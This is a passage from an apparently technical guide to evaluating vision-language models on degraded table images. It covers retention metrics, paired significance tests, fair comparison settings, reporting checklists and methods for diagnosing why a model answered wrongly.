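| InternVL3.5-38B | 61.52 | 0.941 | 0.650 | 40.0 | 0.722 |
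| InternVL3.5-14B | 55.45 | 0.912 | 0.738 | 40.9 | 0.720 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.70 | 0.931 | 0.762 | 37.9 | 0.706 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 48.79 | 0.910 | 0.665 | 32.4 | 0.666 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 26.36 | 0.982 | 0.805 | 21.2 | 0.593 |

Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking has the highest clean accuracy, almost 7 points above Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over the degraded conditions, the two are almost level, at about 70%. In its worst condition, Qwen answers 48.8% of the questions correctly and Gemini 61.5%. Someone with clean files should prefer Qwen, while someone who can't control the quality of the images has good reason to choose Gemini. The index values follow from the formula:

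Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking: ∛(0.7818 × 0.892 × 0.624) = ∛0.435 = 0.758

Gemini 3 Flash: ∛(0.7152 × 0.980 × 0.860) = ∛0.603 = 0.845

### Where these measures mislead

A weak system can have high retention, as the two-stage system with GPT-5.1 does. The combined index handles this case well by ranking that system last.

But the index doesn't reward clean accuracy in the way its formula suggests. Clean accuracy multiplied by worst-case retention is simply the accuracy in the worst condition, so the formula reduces to

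combined index = ∛(accuracy in worst condition/100 × average retention)

Clean accuracy now appears only as the denominator of average retention, so raising it can lower the index. Suppose two models both score 60% in every degraded condition, but one scores 70% on clean images and the other 80%. The first gets an index of 0.801 and the second 0.766, even though the second does better on clean images and equally well on degraded ones. Cheng and colleagues intended the index to balance performance on clean images against robustness, but the separate figures are a better guide to that balance.

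Retention can also fall when a model's worst-case accuracy improves. Cheng and colleagues compared prompting for a direct answer with prompting for written reasoning first. On the structured questions, reasoning raised the clean accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct (2025) from 49.39% to 76.06%, but its worst-case retention fell from 0.632 to 0.594. The researchers conclude that reasoning doesn't reliably help in the worst case. But the model's worst-case accuracy rose from about 31% to 45% with reasoning, and the other two models they tested also improved on this measure.

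The researchers note that InternVL3.5-14B has better worst-case retention (0.738) than the 38B version (0.650). In their worst cases, however, the two models answer 40.9% and 40.0% of the questions correctly, a difference of three questions. The 38B model has lower retention mainly because it is more accurate on the undegraded images.

Average retention has a further problem because the formula replaces any ratio above 1 with 1. If a model scores 10% higher than its clean accuracy in one condition and 10% lower in another, the plain average is 1 but the capped average is 0.95. The cap removes every gain, while unlucky losses still count in full, so chance alone can lower the score. If degradation had no effect on a model and chance moved the ratio by about 0.03 from one condition to the next, the capped average would still be about 0.988. The cap also hides gains that can reveal a problem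 with the clean images.

Cheng and colleagues probably calculated their 95% intervals without the cap. For Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, they give an interval for average retention of 0.950 to 1.005, and a capped average can't exceed 1.

Worst-case retention is biased downward, because the lowest of 15 results is likely to be an unlucky one. Suppose a model's clean accuracy is 70% and its true accuracy is 63% in every degraded condition, so its true retention is 0.90. If chance moves each result by about 2 points, independently of the others, the lowest of the 15 will be about 3.5 points too low on average, and worst-case retention will come out near 0.85. With 100 questions instead of 330, chance has almost twice the effect, and the figure would be about 0.81. The minimum also tends to be lower when a test has more conditions, so worst-case retention across 15 conditions isn't comparable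 with worst-case retention across 50.

Chance can't explain the largest losses in OCR-Robust, where several models lost more than 40% of their clean accuracy on the structured questions under the strongest color shift. To separate a real weakness from bad luck, the tester can rerun the worst condition with new random seeds and report the average of the new runs. Naming the condition also matters because two models may have their worst results under different kinds of damage.

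### A group result is not a table result

Of the 330 structured questions, 100 are about tables, 150 about charts and 80 about geometry diagrams. The paper does not give separate scores for the three types. Average worst-case retention was 0.676 on the structured questions and 0.826 on the rest of the benchmark, which includes documents, signs, receipts and other images. Cheng and colleagues conclude that charts and tables are substantially more fragile than documents. The published figures support this for the structured questions as a whole, but they do not show whether it holds for tables in particular.

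Charts could account for much of the difference. Many charts use color to link a line or bar to its label, so moving the color layers apart may damage them more than it damages black text in a grid. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking answered 97 fewer questions correctly in the worst condition than on clean images. In principle, that loss could be entirely on charts and diagrams, or it could include most of the 100 table questions. Anyone with the answers to the individual questions could find out by scoring the table questions separately, though the results would be less certain than those for the whole group.

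### The figures to print

A report should always give the number of correct answers on clean images and under each degraded condition, with the number of questions. From these, readers can calculate any of the measures above. Because the test has a paired design, the report can also show how many answers changed in each direction. An invented example with 240 questions looks like this:

| Condition | Correct | Accuracy | Points lost | Retention | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | No answer |
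|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 192 | 80.0% | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| Blur, 3 pixels | 168 | 70.0% | 10.0 | 0.875 | 32 | 8 | 9 |
| Watermark, 30% opacity | 180 | 75.0% | 5.0 | 0.938 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Skew, 2 degrees | 195 | 81.3% | −1.3 | 1.016 | 7 | 10 | 1 |

Retention is not capped at 1, so the value under skew remains 1.016. The "no answer" column counts refusals, empty replies and rejected images. These all score zero, but they mean something different to a user than a wrong number does. Under blur, they account for nine of the 72 questions without a correct answer. A significance test is needed to tell whether a difference as small as the one under skew is meaningful.

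The report should describe the scoring rule in enough detail for someone else to apply it, including how the software normalizes answers, the tolerance for calculated values, and the name and version of any judge. The same version of the judge should score answers for clean and degraded images. For transcriptions, the report should specify the TEDS formula and how it treats header tags, and give the share of cells whose value and labels are all correct.

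A report that gives an average over conditions should list those conditions. In this example, the average retention is 0.943. Adding three more conditions as mild as the skew would raise it to about 0.98 without any change in the model.

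## Comparing models fairly

Published scores sometimes show one model overtaking another as the images get worse. The model that moves ahead may be better at reading degraded images, but chance or a difference in settings can produce the same result.

### MirageTVQA

In *Lost in Translation and Noise*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced MirageTVQA to test models on damaged tables in many languages. They chose about 250 English tables from sources such as Wikipedia, financial documents and scientific papers, and used language models to translate them, for a total of 24 languages. For each table, a person wrote one question and Gemini wrote ten more. The researchers rendered every table cleanly, then made several noisy versions with random mixtures of rotation, perspective tilt, blur, JPEG compression and scanning marks.

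They report noisy scores for four models, on the 2,618 English questions only. An answer counts as correct if it exactly matches the reference:

| Model (2025) | Clean | Noisy | Correct answers, clean to noisy | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.52% | 16.50% | 668 to 432 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 23.15% | 20.36% | 606 to 533 | 0.88 |
| "Qwen 2.5 VL 8B" | 17.53% | 16.62% | 459 to 435 | 0.95 |
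| Gemma-3 27B | 13.79% | 12.87% | 361 to 337 | 0.93 |

The 72B model leads the 32B model by 2.4 points on clean images and trails it by 3.9 on noisy ones. The paper's abstract reports a drop of over 35% "for the best models", but only the 72B model lost that much. The other three lost between 5% and 12% of their clean accuracy.

The 72B model lost more than three times as many answers as a smaller model from the same family, which is odd. Noise may affect it more, but failed or cut-off replies would look the same in the scores, and the researchers don't report how many there were. Rerunning the 72B model would be the obvious first check.

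The third row's label conflicts with another table in the paper, which reports the same 17.53% for Qwen3-8B and 9.85% for a 7B model from the Qwen2.5 family. The row therefore probably belongs to the later Qwen3 family and isn't reliable evidence of how robustness changes with size within Qwen2.5-VL.

Low scores on clean images limit what anyone can conclude from these results. Even the best model got three-quarters of the questions wrong on clean images. Some questions ask for a written explanation, which will almost never match the reference word for word, so part of the test may be impossible to pass. The two weakest models on clean images also have the highest retention. They may have correctly answered only the easiest questions, which are likely to remain answerable when the image is somewhat blurred.

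### Giving every model the same files

MirageTVQA has several noisy versions of each table, and Singh and colleagues don't say whether every model received the same one. If one model gets a slight tilt and another gets a blur over the answer, their replies to that question aren't comparable. Such differences tend to average out over thousands of questions, but they still make the result less precise.

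Sending every model the same saved files avoids this. Researchers can also publish a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file does, so that others can confirm they have the same images.

### Testing whether a loss is real

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions on clean images and again on degraded ones. Its score falls from 74% to 71%:

| | Right on degraded | Wrong on degraded |
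|---|---|---|
| Right on clean | 660 | 80 |
| Wrong on clean | 50 | 210 |

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 130 answers that changed. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for checking whether a compressed language model has become worse than the original. It also suits degraded images, because both cases compare two sets of answers to the same questions.

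If the damage had no effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b newly wrong and c newly right answers, the test statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = (80 − 50) / √130 ≈ 2.6

A z above 1.96 meets the usual 5% standard for significance. Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about 1% of the time. The estimated loss is 3 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 5.2.

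Ignoring the pairing gives a different result. The usual formula for two separate samples is

z = (0.74 − 0.71) / √(0.74 × 0.26/1000 + 0.71 × 0.29/1000) ≈ 1.5

By this formula, a loss this large would happen by chance about 13% of the time, so a tester who used it would conclude that the loss might not be real. The formula allows for one sample having harder questions, which can't happen when both samples contain the same questions. Pairing also saves money. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

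When few answers change, an exact version of the test based on coin-toss probabilities is safer than z. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version because they only want to detect losses. Degraded images sometimes raise scores, so a two-sided version makes more sense here. For the earlier invented test with 240 questions, it gives these results:

| Condition | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Probability by chance |
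|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, 3 pixels | 32 | 8 | 0.0002 |
| Watermark, 30% opacity | 18 | 6 | 0.02 |
| Skew, 2 degrees | 7 | 10 | 0.63 |

The gain under skew is well within chance.

Singh and colleagues don't report how many answers changed in each direction, but their totals limit what those numbers could be. Even if the 72B model got none of the same questions right on both the clean and noisy images, z would be about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its loss. Gemma's net loss of 24 answers would be significant only if fewer than about 150 answers changed in total, which readers can't check.

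### When answers change without any damage

A model can give different answers to the same question. Kübler and colleagues note that this happens even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests.

Running the clean images twice shows how much of the change comes from this instability. If 100 of the 1,000 answers change between two clean runs, then the damage probably didn't cause most of the 130 changes in the example. The test is still valid, because random changes should be equally likely in both directions.

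Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces random variation in the overall score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) shows that when question difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance of the overall score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this can change the model's accuracy. McNemar's test doesn't work with averaged scores, but the tester can calculate the loss for each question and the standard error of the mean loss.

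Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change, since they lengthen the benchmark without helping to detect a loss. They shortened one benchmark by almost half this way. The method is unsuitable for measuring retention, because removing the stable questions makes the loss look larger than it is.

### When several questions share a table

McNemar's test treats the questions as independent. In MirageTVQA, each table has 11 questions, so one blurred header can spoil several answers. The 2,618 questions therefore provide less information than the same number of questions about separate tables.

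Miller measured the size of this effect for Anthropic models on existing text benchmarks. On DROP, where many questions share a passage, the standard error was three times as large after allowing for the grouping. On RACE-H, which has only a few questions per passage, it was 10% larger. As a rough guide, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of questions per table and ρ is the correlation between changes on the same table. With 11 questions and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is √2, or about 1.4, and the 2,618 questions are worth only about 1,300 independent ones.

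A tester can avoid guessing the correlation by resampling whole tables. MirageTVQA has roughly 238 English tables, so the computer draws 238 at random with replacement, which means some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the questions for each table it draws, on both clean and noisy images, and calculates the loss. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the losses form the interval. *Seeing vs. Counting* (Liu, 2026), a study of how models count structures in diagrams, uses this method alongside McNemar's test but resamples images instead of tables.

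Degraded copies of the same table made with different random seeds should stay together too. A tester limited to about 2,600 questions will usually learn more from 1,300 tables with two questions each than from 238 tables with 11 each.

### Testing whether two models' losses differ

Suppose model A is the one in the example above, with 80 newly wrong answers and 50 newly right. On the same questions, model B has 55 newly wrong and 45 newly right, a loss of 1 point. A's loss is significant (z = 2.6) and B's isn't (z = 1.0), but that doesn't show that B is more robust.

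To test that, the tester needs the difference between the losses. For each question i, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

dᵢ = (A clean − A degraded) − (B clean − B degraded)

The average of dᵢ is 2 points. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the standard error of this average is about 1.5 points, so z is only 1.3 and the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 5. B could still be slightly less robust than A.

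Models often fail on the same damaged cells, which makes the estimated difference between them more precise. Calculating dᵢ for each question accounts for this automatically. To compare retention instead, the tester can resample the tables, calculate both models' retention on each resample, and subtract one from the other.

In MirageTVQA, the losses of the 72B and 32B models differ by 6.2 points, or 163 answers. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, even with some allowance for questions that share a table. But a significance test doesn't show whether image noise or a fault in the run caused the gap.

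### Many models and many conditions

A tester who makes more comparisons is more likely to find one that looks significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false finding in 19% of the simulations.

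Six open models scored between 23.8% and 29.1% on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple tests, but only three did afterward.

Holm's method is a simple correction for running several tests. With k tests, the tester compares the smallest probability with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first probability above its threshold. In the 240-question example, blur passes easily (0.0002 against 0.0167) and the watermark passes narrowly (0.0227 against 0.025). With 15 conditions, the watermark result would probably fail.

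Four models under 15 conditions give 90 pairwise comparisons. It is better to choose one main comparison in advance, such as the average loss over all conditions, and treat the rest as leads to follow up.

Large differences remain significant after these corrections. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) tested four older open models on 2,000 shared items. Their accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 94.2% on clean inputs and from 41.3% to 59.9% under stress, where every pair of models still differed significantly after Holm's correction. The small differences in clean accuracy can't explain the gap under stress. The stress combined blurred images with misleading documents, so these figures don't show the effect of blur alone.

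### Answering directly or reasoning first

Statistical tests can't correct for a comparison made under unsuitable settings. Among the settings that testers control, written reasoning has some of the largest effects. Yang and colleagues ran five models on TableVista with direct-answer prompting, then again with reasoning:

| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 72.1% | 95.6% | 23.5 |
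| Gemma-4-31B (2026) | 54.3% | 86.1% | 31.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (February 2026) | 51.4% | 96.2% | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 49.4% | 91.5% | 42.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) | 43.8% | 86.0% | 42.2 |

With direct answers, GPT-5.4 leads Qwen3.5-27B by almost 21 points. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B leads by 0.6 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Gemma is slightly ahead of Qwen3.5-27B with direct answers but 10 points behind it with reasoning.

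The gains can't be credited to the words "think step by step" alone. The researchers also switched on the built-in thinking mode of models that have one, and the last row compares two separately trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B.

Yang and colleagues used direct answers for their main results because reasoning brought the models' scores so close together. That is sensible for a benchmark meant to separate models, but a company that will let its model reason should test it with reasoning. Reasoning also helps measure robustness because it raises accuracy on clean images, which leaves more correct answers that damage could turn wrong.

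The reasoning scores are averages over all ten visual versions of TableVista. Yang and colleagues don't report them separately for clean and noisy images, so the effect of noise on these models' reasoning is unknown.

Output limits matter more when models reason before answering. TableVista allowed most open models 8,192 tokens per reply and the GPT models 16,000. A model that runs out of tokens before giving its answer fails for a reason unrelated to the image, so the tester should record how many replies were cut off.

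### Image size

Two models can receive different amounts of visual detail from the same file even if their resizing rules are the same. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) gave InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B identical images at six sizes. The number of visual tokens varied widely for Qwen but stayed within a narrow range for InternVL, which cuts images into tiles. Raising the number of tokens improved accuracy on several benchmarks. A "low resolution" condition may therefore remove much more visual detail from one model's input than from the other's.

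A tester can instead give every model roughly the same number of tokens. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) set limits of 64 to 1,024 tokens per table image. The researchers could shrink images to fit any limit for the Qwen models, but Gemma 4 accepts only certain settings, so its limits were 64, 121, 256, 529 and 1,089.

The image token limit can affect a model's results more than the damage does. At 32 by 32 pixels per token, as in Qwen3-VL, the earlier example table of 2,000 by 1,000 pixels needs about 1,950 tokens. A limit of 1,024 tokens shrinks its 20-pixel digits to about 14 pixels, and a limit of 256 shrinks them to about 7, which is too small to read reliably even without blur.

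Default settings are right for comparing products because most customers will use them. Equal token counts are better for comparing how well the models themselves read. Evaluators should state which comparison they are making and give the image dimensions that each model received.

### Code and image tools

Many models can now write and run programs while they answer. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (Dutta, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps with faulty tables. The researchers made 506 distorted versions of Wikipedia tables and kept the original questions and answers. Some tables had wrong characters, such as an S for a 5, or swapped decimal separators, and others had shifted columns or merged rows. The errors were in the tables' content and the images were sharp, so the scores don't measure robustness to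 blur or skew.

The researchers tested two frontier models in May 2026, with and without a sandbox, an isolated environment where a model can run Python:

| Model and input | Original tables | Distorted tables | Distorted ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, image only | 70.36% | 58.30% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4, image and code | 81.62% | 65.74% | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, image only | 85.94% | 63.13% | 0.73 |
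| Claude Opus 4.6, image and code | 87.35% | 75.49% | 0.86 |

Without code, GPT-5.4 keeps a larger share of its accuracy than Claude Opus 4.6 does, but with code it keeps a smaller share. Claude is more accurate in all four comparisons, so GPT-5.4's advantage without code comes from its lower starting score.

Accuracy with code on the distorted tables also rose, to 71.74% for GPT-5.4 and 83.96% for Claude, when the prompt warned the models about distortions and explained how to handle them. A tester who warns one model about distortions should give every other model the same warning.

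The paper doesn't make clear whether the sandbox also contained the table as a data file when the model received an image. If it did, the models could have read the numbers from the file. GPT-5.4 scored almost the same with only the file (64.61% on distorted tables) as it did when given an image, which is consistent with it reading the file in both cases but doesn't prove it. In a test of degraded images, the sandbox should contain only the image.

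A model that can run code may straighten a skewed table or enlarge a blurred cell before reading it, so its score measures the model and its tools together. That score is useful to customers who will have the same tools, but it should be ranked separately from the scores of models that receive the image once.

Each method should also get the same number of attempts. Liu had Gemini 3.8 Flash transcribe 96 large grid diagrams twice, once upright and once from a rotated copy, and used cropped views to settle disagreements. The model transcribed 86 of the grids perfectly. As a control, Liu replaced the rotated reading with a second upright one and kept the crop checks, and the model got only 57 right. Without that control, it would have been hard to tell whether the rotation helped or just the second attempt.

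### Model versions

A model's family and size don't identify it well enough. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* gives whole-page scores for three 27B Qwen models released within about six months:

| Model | Clean | Real copies | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (February 2026) | 72.07 | 65.92 | 6.15 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (April 2026) | 70.20 | 59.18 | 11.02 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) | 80.45 | 73.59 | 6.86 |

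The April model did worse than the February model on both kinds of page and lost almost twice as many points. An update can therefore make a model worse at this task.

An online service may point a general model name such as "latest" to a new version from one week to the next. If the model is updated between the clean and degraded runs, the change of model will look like an effect of the damage. The tester should use a dated identifier, as Yang and colleagues did for GPT-5.4, and mix clean and degraded images within the same run.

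### Training on the same kinds of damage

A model may do well on blurred tables because its developers trained it on them. Customers benefit from this training if it also improves results on their own images. Comparing the model with others becomes misleading when its training images come from the same generator as the test images, as with TableMoE, which was fine-tuned on WildStruct's damage.

*WeVisDoc* (2026) describes a document parser whose developers deliberately trained it partly on degraded pages, after checking that the text was still readable. PureDocBench reports that WeVisDoc-4B lost 1.60 points on simulated damage and 10.45 on real copies, compared with averages of 4.14 and 12.99 for parsers of its type. Its loss was about 2.5 points smaller than average in both cases, so its advantage isn't limited to simulated damage. But those 2.5 points are about 60% of the average loss on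 simulated damage and only 20% of the average loss on real copies. The model may also be better for other reasons, and comparing it with a version trained only on clean pages would show how much the degraded pages helped.

Training can also lower a model's retention while improving its accuracy. Dutta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on a mixture of original and distorted tables. Its accuracy rose from 30.43% to 39.13% on distorted tables and from 32.61% to 55.87% on the originals, so its retention, the ratio of distorted to original accuracy, fell from 0.93 to 0.70. Accuracy rose from 50% to 95% on tables with stray characters but fell from 67% to 33% on tables with vertically shifted columns, though the test set had very few tables of each type.

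Developers of closed models rarely disclose which kinds of image damage their models were trained on. A tester can make overlap with the training data less likely by adding a type of damage that common image libraries don't offer, or by photographing some of the tables.

### Developers who test their own models

Developers know their own model's best prompt, image size and output format, but usually know much less about their competitors' models. This can favor their product even if they are honest. Baidu's Real5 and LlamaIndex's ParseBench-2 both come from companies whose products did well on them.

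Using someone else's benchmark removes only part of this advantage. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) reports an average of 76.29 for its model over the three versions of PureDocBench, the highest for any parser that converts a page in one step. WeVisDoc-4B scores 75.57 in the benchmark's own results. The paper's scores for an older model, Youtu-Parsing, exactly match the benchmark's published ones, which suggests that the developers copied the other models' scores and ran only their own model. If so, the 0.7-point lead could come from a difference in settings.

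Checking the answer key can also introduce bias. A developer that investigates only its own model's failures will find the mistakes in the key that lower that model's score and miss those that lower competitors' scores. Doulcet and colleagues avoided this by reviewing every parser's lowest-scoring pages in at least three rounds. Mistakes that wrongly raise a score are harder to find this way because they don't produce low scores.

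The best remedy is to release every model's answers along with the images. Others can then rescore the answers, count how many changed in each direction, and rerun a few models to check whether the scores are reproducible.

### The newest models

There are few results on matched clean and degraded tables for frontier models from the second half of 2026. PureDocBench has the most recent ones, for models released up to September 2026, but they cover only transcription. Over whole pages, Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) ranks sixth on the clean versions and first on the real copies. Its score on the real copies is 75.73, compared with 75.27 for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and 74.99 for GLM-5.3-Flash (August 2026). PureDocBench doesn't give confidence intervals for these scores, so the order of the three is uncertain. The available model outputs are public, so anyone could use them to calculate paired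 intervals by page.

TableVista seems to be the most recent paired test of table question answering with published results, and its newest models are from spring 2026. ParseBench-2 includes newer models but no paired images. Anyone choosing between late-2026 models for damaged tables will therefore have to run their own test.

### A reporting checklist

The entries below describe an invented comparison of two models under one kind of blur:

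| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Models | A and B, each with its full dated identifier |
| Dates | 16 to 18 November 2026, clean and degraded images mixed in every run |
| Images | 240 tables with one question each, the same files for both models, checksums published |
| Image size received | A: 2,000 × 1,000 pixels; B: 1,568 × 784 pixels (default settings) |
| Prompt | Full text published, no warning about damage |
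| Reasoning | On, medium effort for both |
| Temperature and output limit | Provider's default temperature, 16,000 tokens |
| Attempts | One per question, plus a second clean run to measure instability |
| Tools | None |
| Replies without an answer | Refusals, rejected images and cut-off replies, counted separately for each condition |
| Changed answers | A: 32 newly wrong, 8 newly right; B: 22 newly wrong, 10 newly right |
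| Loss with 95% interval | A: 10.0 points (5.0 to 15.0); B: 5.0 points (0.4 to 9.6) |
| Difference between the losses | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8), so the test doesn't establish that B is more robust |
| Number of comparisons | One, chosen before the test |
| Training on similar damage | A: yes, according to its developer; B: unknown |
| Who ran the test | A customer with no financial interest in either model |
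| Released material | Images, answer key, scoring code and every reply |

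## Finding out why a model failed

When a model answers a question about a degraded table image incorrectly, its user needs to know whether a better scan would help. The wrong answer alone rarely shows this, because very different mistakes can produce it. A tester can narrow down the cause by repeating the question under four controls: giving the model the correct table as text, asking it to transcribe the cells it needs, cropping the image to those cells, and straightening or restoring the image.

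### Five causes of the same wrong answer

In the earlier ferry table with summer and winter columns, Island carried the most passengers in the summer of 2024 (23.9 thousand), followed by North (22.1) and Harbor (19.2). A model could wrongly answer "North" for any of these reasons:

| Cause | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Misread character | Reads Island's 23.9 as 20.9 |
| Lost alignment | Slips into the adjacent winter column, where North leads |
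| Wrong structure | Assigns the heading "2024" to the 2023 columns, where North also leads |
| Faulty reasoning | Reads all three values correctly but picks the second highest |
| Invented value | Can't read Island's figure and makes up 21.5 |

A sharper image could fix the misread character and probably the invented value. It would do nothing for the faulty reasoning.

### The four controls

The first test replaces the image with the correct table as text, because this takes little effort and can rule out the image as the cause of the failure. HTML is the best format, since it preserves merged cells. If the model still gets the question wrong, it may be reasoning badly or misinterpreting the headers, or the answer key may be wrong. If it gets the question right, it probably failed to read the image. The text has to come from the source table, because text-extraction pipelines like those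 in OCR-Robust introduce their own reading errors.

The tester can also supply only the evidence cells, as Jiang and colleagues did with FinQA's supporting facts. A model that answers correctly from those cells but not from the whole table as text has trouble finding the right cells even when every character is legible.

In the transcription control, the tester shows the model the damaged image again and asks it to transcribe the evidence cells with their labels and headers, without the original question. A correct value next to the wrong label suggests lost alignment, and a heading over the wrong columns suggests wrong structure. A value with one or two wrong characters is probably a misreading. A value that looks nothing like the right one and appears nowhere else in the table is probably invented. If the whole transcription is correct, the model can read the cells, so the original mistake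 more likely came from how it searched for them or used them.

A wrong value can match another cell by coincidence. In a table of 100 random two-digit numbers, a random wrong number has a 67% chance of appearing somewhere. With three-digit numbers, the chance is just over 10%, so tables with longer numbers make this control more reliable.

Misread figures should be counted separately from misplaced ones. An unrelated October 2026 paper, also called *TableVision*, did this for historical tables. Textract, Amazon's text-extraction service, recovered 76.7% of the digits but put only one of 1,494 figures in the right cell. The paper's main reading system got all but 12 cells right. It misread seven figures, dropped one, and shifted two others sideways, and each shift made two cells wrong.

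The paper also checks columns against their printed totals. All 12 of the system's wrong cells were in columns that failed this check. But when weaker open-source tools read the tables, 23 columns passed even though none of them was entirely correct. Their wrong figures happened to add up to some number in the total row.

The transcription prompt in *MInfoVisQA* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for visual question answering, is a good starting point. Under this prompt, the model must transcribe every cell with its row and column spans, list anything uncertain, and not answer any question. Asking for the whole table avoids revealing which cells matter.

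Cropping tests whether the model can read the characters when it doesn't have to find them. The tester cuts out each evidence cell and asks the model to type its contents. Services shrink large images, so a small crop may reach the model with more pixels per digit than the full table did. Pasting the crop onto a white canvas of the original size avoids this. If the model reads the digits at that size, it had trouble finding the cell. If it reads them only when the crop is enlarged, the image was too small.

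When a table image is split, the cuts should not run through cells. Xiao and colleagues built a system called DEC, in which a general vision-language model decides how to split, enhance and correct table images for a document parser. On 51 large tables, cutting at fixed positions lowered the TEDS score of PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 from 82.6 to 82.0, while choosing the cuts to suit each table raised it to 87.3.

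Restoration comes last because it changes the whole image and can itself do harm. On a set of 1,977 hard tables, applying all of DEC's enhancements to every image lowered TEDS from 67.8 to 66.0, while selecting them case by case raised it to 68.3. So if a model still fails on a restored image, the damage may still be the cause. AI restoration tools can also add strokes that weren't in the original, so it is safer to start with straightening and contrast adjustment. If the damage was simulated, a better test is to return to the clean image and reapply the damage, leaving out one operation at a time.

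The original question and each control need several runs. Otherwise, a correct answer that the model reached by chance could be mistaken for an effect of the control. Running the controls on some questions the model originally got right shows how often they cause new errors.

### One failed question, step by step

Suppose the ferry table is 1,600 pixels wide with rows 40 pixels high. The tester blurs it and rotates it by 2 degrees, so that the right side is higher. The summer 2024 column is 1,000 pixels to the right of the route names, so its values sit about 35 pixels above their labels, almost a full row. Asked for the busiest route in the summer of 2024, the model answers "Harbor". The invented results below show how the controls would explain this:

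| Control | Model's reply | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct table as text | Island | The model can follow the headers and compare the values |
| Transcribe the evidence cells | North 19.2, Harbor 28.9, Island blank | The values have moved up one row, and one digit is wrong |
| Crop to each cell | North 22.1, Harbor 19.2, Island 28.9 | The model misreads the 3 in 23.9 even without having to search |
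| Straighten the full image | Island, with 28.9 | The skew caused the wrong answer, and the misreading remains |

The original answer already contained a clue, because a model that had simply read the wrong column would have answered "North".

With the scan straightened, the model picks the right route but still gives the wrong figure for it. If the user asked for the total across all three routes, the answer would be 70.2 thousand instead of 65.2 thousand. This user should straighten the scans to compare routes, but would also need sharper scans to extract the numbers.

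### TableVista's audit of 100 errors

Yang and colleagues looked for causes by hand. They drew 100 random errors made by GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B on TableVista and sorted them as follows:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Table understanding | 54% |
| – spatial alignment | 32% |
| – structure parsing | 22% |
| Reasoning and calculation | 29% |
| Visual perception | 12% |

The researchers give no cause for the other 5%. Misread text alone explained only 4% of the errors, and they conclude that keeping track of the table's layout is the main difficulty. The 54% figure has a margin of error of about 10 points because it is based on 100 errors. The audit covers only two models, and the researchers don't report how many errors came from each model or from damaged images.

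The 4% may also be too low. The researchers present the earlier case, in which the model read 11.8 as 15.8, as a spatial alignment failure, although they note that the model kept to the correct rows. The misread digit flipped a comparison, so someone who saw only the final answer could easily blame lost alignment or faulty reasoning.

In another of their cases, the model misread the question, but the mistake looks even more like a reasoning error. The question was part of a simulated photo and asked which sector, among those that met a condition, had the largest decrease in foreign-controlled share. GPT-5.4 read all the relevant numbers correctly but missed the word "largest", so it listed both qualifying sectors instead of one. Supplying the question as text would show whether missing that word was the only problem.

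Jiang and colleagues found a very different pattern in 405 errors by Qwen3-VL-8B on table images without added damage. About half (199) were reasoning errors, 83 involved cell colors (tested with a special set of questions), 57 were misread or missed content, and only 27 came from looking in the wrong place. A language model assigned most of these causes by comparing each wrong reply with the correct table. The two studies used different questions, models and definitions, so neither breakdown reliably predicts the causes of errors in another test. Yang and colleagues could make their breakdown more reliable by running the transcription control on the same 100 errors.

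### Finding the cells before answering

If models mainly struggle to find the right cells, making them do that as a separate step should help. *TableVision* (April 2026), the benchmark of tables with multi-level headers, tests this by training Qwen3-VL-8B to work in two stages. The model first writes the coordinates of the relevant headers and cells, then answers with those coordinates in its prompt. *TableVision* compares this with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reason and answer in one step.

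| Setting | Perception (513 questions) | Reasoning (425) | Analysis (363) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 80.3% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 59.3% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.8% | 61.6% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Two stages | about 79% | 73.1% | 59.2% | 71.6% |
| Correct coordinates supplied | 85.8% | 83.9% | 67.5% | 80.0% |

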